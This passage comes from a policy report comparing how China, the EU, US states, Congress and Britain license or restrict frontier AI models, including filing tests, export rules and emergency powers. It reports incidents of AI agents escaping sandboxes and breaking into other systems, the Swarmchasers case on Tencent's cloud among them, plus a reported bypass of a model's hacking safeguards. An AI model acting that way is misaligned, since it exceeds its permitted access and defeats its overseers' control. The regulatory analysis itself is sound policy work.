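2. It files its algorithm with the authorities. This duty is older than the chatbots. As 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, explain, China introduced it in March 2022 for algorithms that recommend content, and extended it to synthetic media in January 2023.
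3. It files the service as a whole through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and includes the security assessment. The CAC decides whether to accept the filing.
4. After acceptance, it displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

The Measures mention only the assessment and the algorithm filing. The authorities added the third step, which resembles a licence, while putting the Measures into practice. A company that simply connects its app to another provider's filed model only has to register with the local office.

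The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest count, reports that 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so 497 more completed filing in the next ten months. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures count neither models nor companies.

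In September and October alone, the CAC accepted 133 services, more than two a day. Reviewing a full safety case for each would take a very large staff.

Foreign companies have to file too. Apple's AI system for iPhones completed its filing on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). At the end of September, the industry ministry's records for several iPhones sold in China began listing the filing numbers of Apple's system and two Alibaba models.

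### What the authorities can order

Officials can inspect a provider at any time. The provider then has to explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter.

Penalties come mainly from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, the Measures let officials issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or set a deadline for corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious. Serious offences can lead to prosecution. The CAC can also have a foreign service blocked if the service breaks the rules.

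These powers would be enough to take the Hangzhou developer's chatbot offline, and using them would be much faster than going to court. But the inspectors would have to know about the 25-point result or ask for it, and they usually ask about data and content.

### What the filing tests look for

The standards committee TC260 published the detailed test in 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The English version, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including inciting subversion, harming the country's image and spreading pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others deal with unfair business practices and people's rights, such as privacy.

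The company has to prepare a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It then checks its model as follows:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

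The last test stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

A model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass, a failure rate of 5 percent. The hypothetical authority in the safety-case calculation would accept at most 0.2 percent. A 5 percent failure rate makes sense for offensive content, where one bad answer usually does limited harm, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a nerve agent.

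The same document's overview does mention the scientists' red lines. It tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and it mentions the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But neither self-replication nor help with making biological or chemical weapons appears among the 31 risks, and the document contains no questions or pass marks for them.

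If the Hangzhou developer followed these requirements exactly, it could file a complete and honest report without mentioning its uplift study.

### Internal models and new versions

Because internal use is exempt, a company can train a model and let its own staff use it for months before it has to file. The scientists in Venice suggested requiring expert approval before further training, but the Measures contain no similar requirement.

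A less obvious gap is that the registries generally don't show when a model is updated. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 registry records and found that they track families of models. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share a single entry. Those records end in November 2025, but the CAC's latest notice suggests that little has changed. It lists one filed service that changed its details in September and October 2026, though Chinese companies surely updated more than one model in that time.

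If the Hangzhou developer already has a filed chatbot, it may be able to switch the chatbot to the new model without filing again. Officials would then have no filing to delay, and would have to use their powers of inspection and suspension after the release.

### Open weights and the export rules

The Measures regulate services and do not mention publishing a model's weights. Anyone who builds a public service in China on downloaded weights must file or register it, but someone who runs the weights on a private computer or abroad does not have to. Most large Chinese developers also operate a chatbot, so they file anyway, but the test covers the chatbot with its filters, which are not included with the downloaded weights.

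On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries took comments for a month but immediately required companies to register any transfer of the listed technologies abroad before it happens, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). ChinaTalk found no such interim register in earlier revisions of the list and thinks that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

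On 22 October, an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models and that access through a website, app or API needs no export licence.

The draft contains the sort of thresholds that the scientists left out in Beijing. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a model needs an export licence if it meets any one of these criteria:

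- It has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
- Its training took at least 10^26 operations. This is a hundred times the figure that Trager and colleagues had offered as an example.
- It ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard for intelligence, use or similar measures.

For open-source releases, however, the licence would be automatic. Etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* reports that the commerce ministry describes the procedure as practically "report and go" (即報即出). The government would learn that a company is about to publish the weights of a very powerful model, but it would not routinely check whether the model could help people make weapons.

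Another part of the draft comes much closer to a red line. It would prohibit the export of AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and replicating itself. The commerce ministry says one aim is to keep AI under human control at all times. If adopted, the draft would give Chinese law an outright export ban that mentions self-replication.

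The draft would still ban only the export of such a system, so a Chinese company could go on developing one at home. It also exempts technology that is already public. The item's official name, "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology", suggests that it is aimed at specialised hacking tools. It is less clear whether it would also cover a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking, which is important because most leading models are general-purpose.

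### The rules of 2026

Several other texts have added to the 2023 Measures. They vary a great deal in legal force:

| Text | Date | Does it bind companies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | It is law, but sets general aims for the state |
| Trial measures on AI ethics review | 20 March 2026 | Yes, for the research they cover |
| Opinions on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | No, they are policy guidance |
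| Interim measures on human-like AI companions | In force since 15 July 2026 | Yes |
| Notice on devices with built-in agents | By early November 2026 | Yes, for phones and similar devices |

An amendment of 28 October 2025 added the AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review by lawyers, describes the article as combining support for AI development with attention to ethics and to monitoring and assessing risks. The article gives future regulations a firmer legal basis, but it doesn't by itself require the Hangzhou developer to do anything about 25 points.

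The ethics measures are more relevant to red lines because they apply to research, before any public service exists. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued them with nine other departments. Mondaq's *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点* lists what reviewers should consider, including whether people can control the system and trace responsibility for what it does. A draft from August 2025 required a second review by experts for research on systems that merge humans with machines, steer public opinion, or make highly autonomous decisions. The last category could cover a system able to replicate itself, but a model that helps novices make weapons would not obviously fit any of the three.

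The May opinions deal most directly with loss of control. The CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, wrote them for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The opinions name "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Under the opinions, developers should be able to detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

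The Standard's Reuters report calls these provisions rules that "require" things of developers. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* calls the opinions a policy document, which seems more accurate. Much of the text promotes the use of agents. cnyes' *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展* reports a target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, along with 19 suggested uses. A forthcoming mandatory national standard on agent safety could make some of the advice binding.

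The ministry's notice on devices already does so for phones, tablets and wearables. A phone model with a built-in agent must pass tests of how the agent and the device work together before it goes on the market. The agent should have a unique identity code so others can trace it. Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* adds that a company must send MIIT a plan before updating agents on phones already in use, then report the results, and may offer the update as a full service only after experts have assessed it.

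MIIT will therefore learn of new versions of AI agents on phones, while the CAC's registry omits most new versions of chatbots. There seems to be no technical reason the CAC could not adopt the same rule.

### Who is in charge

No single Chinese agency is responsible for catastrophic risks from AI. Seven bodies issued the 2023 Measures, and each applies them within its own field.

Filing gives the CAC the strongest control over public services. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. MIIT supervises the industry and its devices. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research ethics and, with the Ministry of Commerce, helps decide which technologies may be exported.

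The police investigate crimes, including those people commit with AI. The Ministry of State Security focuses more on foreign threats. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

For the 25-point result, this division could mean that several bodies have some authority but none is responsible for dealing with it. The CAC would see the chatbot, an ethics committee might see the research, and the police would become involved if somebody tried to build the weapon. Once China's leaders know of a problem, they can get the ministries to coordinate quickly if they want to, so the division may matter less than it would in Washington.

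The NDRC has taken on promoting a general AI law, which could settle how responsibilities are divided. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up AI legislation. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports plans for safety standards that cover a system's whole life, and for developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods to lighten the burden on companies, and sandboxes where they could experiment under supervision. The NDRC had already talked in July of speeding up the law, but Wang gave no date for it.

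Officials are still writing narrower rules, which usually start with content. Under a National Data Administration draft of 26 November, AI companies should take reasonable measures against output that endangers national security, breaks the law or conflicts with mainstream values. Companies that do so could face less liability, according to ITHome's *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制*.

### What the authorities have punished

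Chinese regulators enforce their AI rules on a large scale. In the first phase of a national campaign in 2026, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

Earlier cases were similar. The CAC's 2025 campaign began with models that had not completed filing. By that June, platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 2,700 agents under the guidance of local officials. The city's regulators also summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, an app with AI characters, over vulgar conversations. Mondaq's review of 2025 found that penalties nationwide mainly concerned content and missing filings. In 2026 the CAC also acted against two well-known apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI-generated material properly (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

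The authorities are not publicly known to have refused a filing or closed a service over weapons uplift, autonomous replication or any other catastrophic risk. Such a case could have gone unreported, because the CAC names only the services it accepts, and a company whose filing stalls has little reason to announce it. But the CAC readily publicises its campaigns, so it would probably have mentioned closing a service to prevent a biological attack.

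The nearest thing to a test of this supervision came in October 2026, when a research group called Swarmchasers reported that agents running on Tencent's cloud had left their sandbox and tried 2,818 times to get data from a map service owned by Alibaba. Tencent replied that the model belonged to someone else and that it was tightening its network controls. On the same day, China's cabinet called for better assessment of AI risks. Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线* reports no order or penalty against anyone. A mild response may have been reasonable, since most of the attempts failed and the agents were looking for information such as the entrances of parks and zoos. The case doesn't show how the CAC would respond to a more serious incident.

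### A licence or a form of censorship?

China arguably already has the licensing system that Western scientists have asked for. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* calls it "a licencing regime". To enforce a red line, the CAC would need to add a test of whether a model helps people build weapons to the documents that companies already submit.

China adapted its filing system to new AI products within months, without having to wait for a general AI law. The rules on human-like AI companions took effect in mid-July, and by the end of October the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted the first filing for such a service. In the same year, it also began accepting filings for AI that runs on the phone itself.

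Filing can also be read as a form of censorship with a few safety duties attached. The scholars Zou and Zhang found that the 2023 Measures deal particularly with the safety of information content. Qian likewise concludes that the registry exists to monitor AI's effects on public discourse and social stability. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* from Human Rights in China (HRIC) argues that political requirements now shape the design of AI systems themselves.

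On this view, adding a weapons test would be much harder than adding paperwork. An official who can recognise a forbidden remark about Chinese history may be unable to judge whether a model's advice on growing bacteria is sound. The CAC would also have to examine models before their public launch, in laboratories that the Measures do not currently cover.

The first reading seems right about the legal power, which no Western government has in the same form, but the second is right that nobody has used that power against a catastrophic risk. A mandatory standard with a pass mark for replication or weapons uplift would be better evidence that the system can address such risks than more filings would. So would a rule that makes companies file again when a new version is much more capable. The CAC could accept many more chatbot filings without testing whether any of the chatbots help users make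 biological weapons.

The CAC may also be reluctant to use the power freely, for political reasons. The government wants agents and similar products to become nearly universal, and it has promised companies lighter burdens. Blocking a leading Chinese model while American competitors keep releasing theirs would be politically risky for any official. American officials face the same pressure, but they can explain not blocking a model by saying that no law allows it.

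### Why foreign inspectors would be unwelcome

Under the market-access condition that the scientists proposed in Beijing, foreign auditors would examine the national regulator. In China, they would need to look at how the CAC handles filings, which include the lists of words and questions that companies use to censor political speech. Auditors could hardly judge whether the tests are strict enough without seeing these lists. The Chinese government would therefore have to let foreigners assess its control of information at home, which it regards as an internal matter.

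Inspecting the laboratories would also be difficult, because a government that is tightening control over its most advanced models is unlikely to show them to inspectors from a rival country. China's draft export rules would require a licence to export the weights, source code and design of these models. They would also ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data in Chinese law.

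Beijing also distrusts the American AI executives who are asking for restraint. When the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Global Times, also a state newspaper, described Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside its own companies either. It prefers developers' duties, state standards, security assessments and outside testing.

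China Daily compared the American plan to a club that writes its rules before it announces the guest list. The Chinese complaint is partly self-serving, since it also protects Chinese companies from scrutiny. But its main point is reasonable, because few governments would open their laboratories on terms that competitors had drafted without them.

Chinese officials support some international cooperation. When Wang Ruomeng announced faster legislation, he also urged countries to coordinate how they disclose vulnerabilities and respond to risks. Chinese developers also allow more outside testing than American ones in one respect, because anyone abroad can download an open-weight model and examine it without asking Beijing. Only an inspector could examine the models that Chinese companies keep to themselves, and the CAC's filing system does not cover those models either.

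## Western licensing proposals and the laws passed instead

On 16 May 2023, three months before China's Interim Measures took effect, Sam Altman proposed to a United States Senate subcommittee that a new agency license any AI project above a certain level of capability. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, he said the agency "could take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". SecurityWeek reported that he also wanted it to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". This is close to the red line on autonomous replication that the scientists drew in Beijing ten months later.

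Senators from both parties supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, however, Altman (2023) asked for "a combination of licensing or registration requirements". This is looser than requiring a license, because registration alone does not block anything.

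In September 2023 the subcommittee's two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law. Under the framework, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent body, which would issue licences and could audit applicants (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, but Congress has not passed one.

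CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that an agency can't license a technology until somebody defines what needs a licence. In 2023 there were few agreed tests for dangerous capabilities. Critics also suspected OpenAI of wanting a licence that it could afford and smaller rivals could not. A high threshold would partly address this concern, because most start-ups would stay below it. But a start-up that hoped to compete with OpenAI would eventually have to cross the threshold and get a licence.

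### The veto of California's SB 1047

California came closer to licensing in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would not have needed official approval before releasing a model, but the attorney general could have acted against an imminent threat.

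Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made three main objections.

The first was that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a huge one, so a law covering only huge models could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right about small models, but that is a reason for the law to cover more of them as well as the largest ones.

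Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where people use a system and applied strict standards even to basic functions. This objection is sensible for rules about biased hiring software, for example, but weaker for rules about AI helping people make weapons, because a chatbot that answers simple customer questions could still explain how to make a nerve agent.

Finally, he wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he must have meant evidence from tests and forecasts. Supporters of the bill could reply that the safety plans would have produced some of that evidence.

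Businesses worried more about economic harm. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and put the state's position as the global centre of AI at "tremendous risk". That claim is hard to test, but the bill would have covered only a handful of companies, all able to spend $100 million on a single model. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes a complaint that the governor had faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much.

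Exactly one year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It uses the same size threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold was probably not the decisive problem. SB 53 does not ban releasing an unreasonably risky model, and mostly requires developers to publish what they do about risk.

### One model under the EU's AI Act

The EU also rejected licensing for general-purpose models, but it gave its regulator much stronger powers than California gave its own. If the San Francisco developer wanted European customers for its new model, the process under the AI Act and the July 2025 code of practice would be roughly as follows.

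1. **Notification.** The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the Californian threshold. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the line, which may be before training ends.
2. **Testing and protection.** The company must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.
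3. **The framework.** If the company has signed the code's safety and security chapter, it writes down how it will assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also sets the level at which each risk becomes unacceptable, and promises not to proceed above that level. It usually needs outside evaluators as well.
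4. **Release.** The company sends the AI Office its report on the model and puts the model on the market. It does not have to wait for an answer.
5. **Questions.** The Commission can demand documents and information. It can also evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
6. **Correction.** If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can call for better safeguards. It can also restrict the model's availability, or have the company withdraw or recall it.
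7. **Fines.** The maximum is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with turnover above €500 million, the 3 percent figure applies because it exceeds €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

The AI Act sets no threshold for unacceptable weapons uplift. If the developer's framework puts that level at 40 percentage points, a result of 25 does not stop the release. The same is true under the Seoul commitments, but under the Act the company has to defend its chosen level to an official who can investigate and disagree. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

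The EU does ban some AI outright. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. The EU has therefore agreed on a red line with a heavy penalty for a harm that everyone can recognise, but it has not yet done so for AI capabilities that only specialists can measure.

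### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions. His firm represents such companies in Europe, and he had found the office very cooperative until then.

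The next requests followed incidents in which AI agents escaped tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed in October whether the AI Act covered these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

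In response, a Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. The wording of the Act seems to support the lawyers, since a company that loses control of a model has not offered it to anyone. But the Commission has the better practical argument. Otherwise, the most dangerous kind of failure would fall outside the law because it happened during testing.

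Neither reading would help much with the 25-point result, because the developer's model has not escaped and the AI Office does not claim authority over tests that stay in the laboratory. The result falls under the office's authority when the developer releases the model.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires but that the office still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that officials had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

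She said requests for information are the normal first step and investigations may follow. Hardwareluxx reports no finding of a breach and no penalty. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of fines is little evidence of how strict it will be. It does show that the regulator's powers are slow to use compared with the three weeks in which the San Francisco developer plans to release its model.

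### What the American states require

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. In the essay *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the laws' transparency requirements "substantially identical".

- **California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model when they release it and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also covers incident reports and whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.
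- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of similar size, with similar duties. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- **Illinois's SB 315** covers much the same ground as the other two, but also makes developers hire outside auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three to require this.

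The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. Lawmakers in both New York and California dropped the provision that most resembled a red line.

SB 53 turns some self-certification into law, since a company that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. But the company still writes the framework, and it can write a vague one. Bullock cites xAI, which he thinks complies with a "barebones" document that describes its safety practices only in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more. A $1 million fine would also be only 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for a leading developer.

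The audits in Illinois could expose an empty framework, but the audited companies pay for them, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks the audit provisions are well designed, but the law doesn't explicitly let any state agency add detailed rules about who may audit and how. It requires only that auditors be competent and follow "generally accepted" standards, which hardly exist yet for AI.

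Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditing. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct. Certification under SB 813 would have been voluntary, but a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court if someone sued over an injury. Neither bill, in that form, would have let an official block the release of an AI system.

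### The order against Fable 5

The most forceful Western intervention so far relied on none of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking skills.

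The order did not mention Americans. But Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers began regaining access the next day.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Bullock calls it "a de facto licensing regime". It resembles a licence in that Anthropic needed the government to change its mind before it could serve its customers. But unlike a licensing authority, the government did not publish its standards beforehand or give Anthropic a chance to meet them. Anthropic said that the government should be able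 to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The episode also shows that a government can take a model off the market within hours if the model runs only on its developer's servers. This would not have worked if Anthropic had published the weights. It would also work less well against a company that knew its customers' nationalities, because that company could have kept serving Americans.

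### Congress and the state laws

The federal government has put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into replacing them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts the attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws were too "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

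The administration also intervened in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed a law similar to SB 53. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a committee without dissent but died in the senate.

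Supporters of a single national law argue that a company operating in fifty states cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. So far, the three laws on advanced models are so similar that conflicting rules seem to be a small problem for the red lines. The companies have a stronger complaint about laws on other subjects. At a debate in December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that require websites to check their users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so.

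Fiefia replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but not children's safety, deepfakes or fraud. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes his objection to a three-year freeze on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

That freeze came from the Great American AI Act, a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year and the power to license auditors, but it would have blocked state laws on the development of any AI model. Bullock thought it was the best federal proposal so far but opposed it because of the freeze. Chip Roy, a conservative House Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The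 pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties increase with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports and notify the government of serious incidents. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Those that had spent $10 billion would have to keep a government-licensed auditor with permanent access to their records. The bill also sets revenue thresholds.

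The bill would also let the commerce secretary stop the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is how it would work:

1. An auditor who finds such a risk has 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
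4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

A company that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation. Ignoring one order for 90 days could therefore cost $900 million, which, unlike most such penalties, would be enough to worry a leading developer.

No Western law currently provides this power. But this bill requires the government to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas the scientists wanted developers to prove that their models were safe. The risk must also be present or impending. A secretary seems unlikely to persuade a judge that the San Francisco developer's 25 points amount to an imminent catastrophe, so the release would probably go ahead.

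The bill's ordinary standard isn't a red line either, because auditors would assess whether a company has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A very useful model could pass despite giving some weapons uplift.

The emergency power would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to issue another improvised order like the one against Fable 5, although an official could still do so by citing another reason, such as espionage.

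The original bill would have blocked new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Any such bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and the Democrats do not have that many votes.

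A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter protected systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. This definition is closer to the Beijing red lines than anything in the FRONTIER Act, but the bill has far less chance of becoming law under a president who opposes slowing AI down.

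### Britain's missing bill

Before it won the British election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government then announced that it would seek to legislate, but Britain still has no such law. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

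For now, Britain relies on agreements under which companies let the AI Security Institute test their models. In a foreword to the February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, stressed international partnerships, scientific cooperation and the institute, and did not mention legislation. A scientific report is an unlikely place to announce a bill, but his priorities match what the government has done.

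### Who can stop a release before it happens

A licensing authority can keep a model off the market by doing nothing. The Western authorities have to act if they want to stop a model, and most of them can't act before the release:

| Jurisdiction | Who could stop the model | On what ground | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | The Commission | A breach of the AI Act or a serious systemic risk | In practice, after release |
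| United States | The Department of Commerce, through export controls | National security, and only to prevent foreign access | Before or after release |
| California, New York and Illinois | Nobody under the laws on advanced models | None | Never |
| Britain | Nobody | None | Never |

The Department of Commerce therefore comes closest to being able to stop the San Francisco developer in the next three weeks. It would first have to learn of the 25 points, though, and none of the laws clearly requires the company to report them before the release. China's internet regulator could delay a public chatbot, but its filing tests do not cover weapons uplift.

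A regulator that acts after release can concentrate on a few worrying models instead of examining every new version, and it can see how people use them. A model that stays on the developer's own servers can also be withdrawn very quickly, as Fable 5 was. The case for a licence is much stronger when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, or when an internal model might copy itself out of the laboratory. A narrow licence covering only those two situations would avoid many of the objections to the 2023 proposals, but neither Congress nor the Commission has proposed one.

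### What each capital defends

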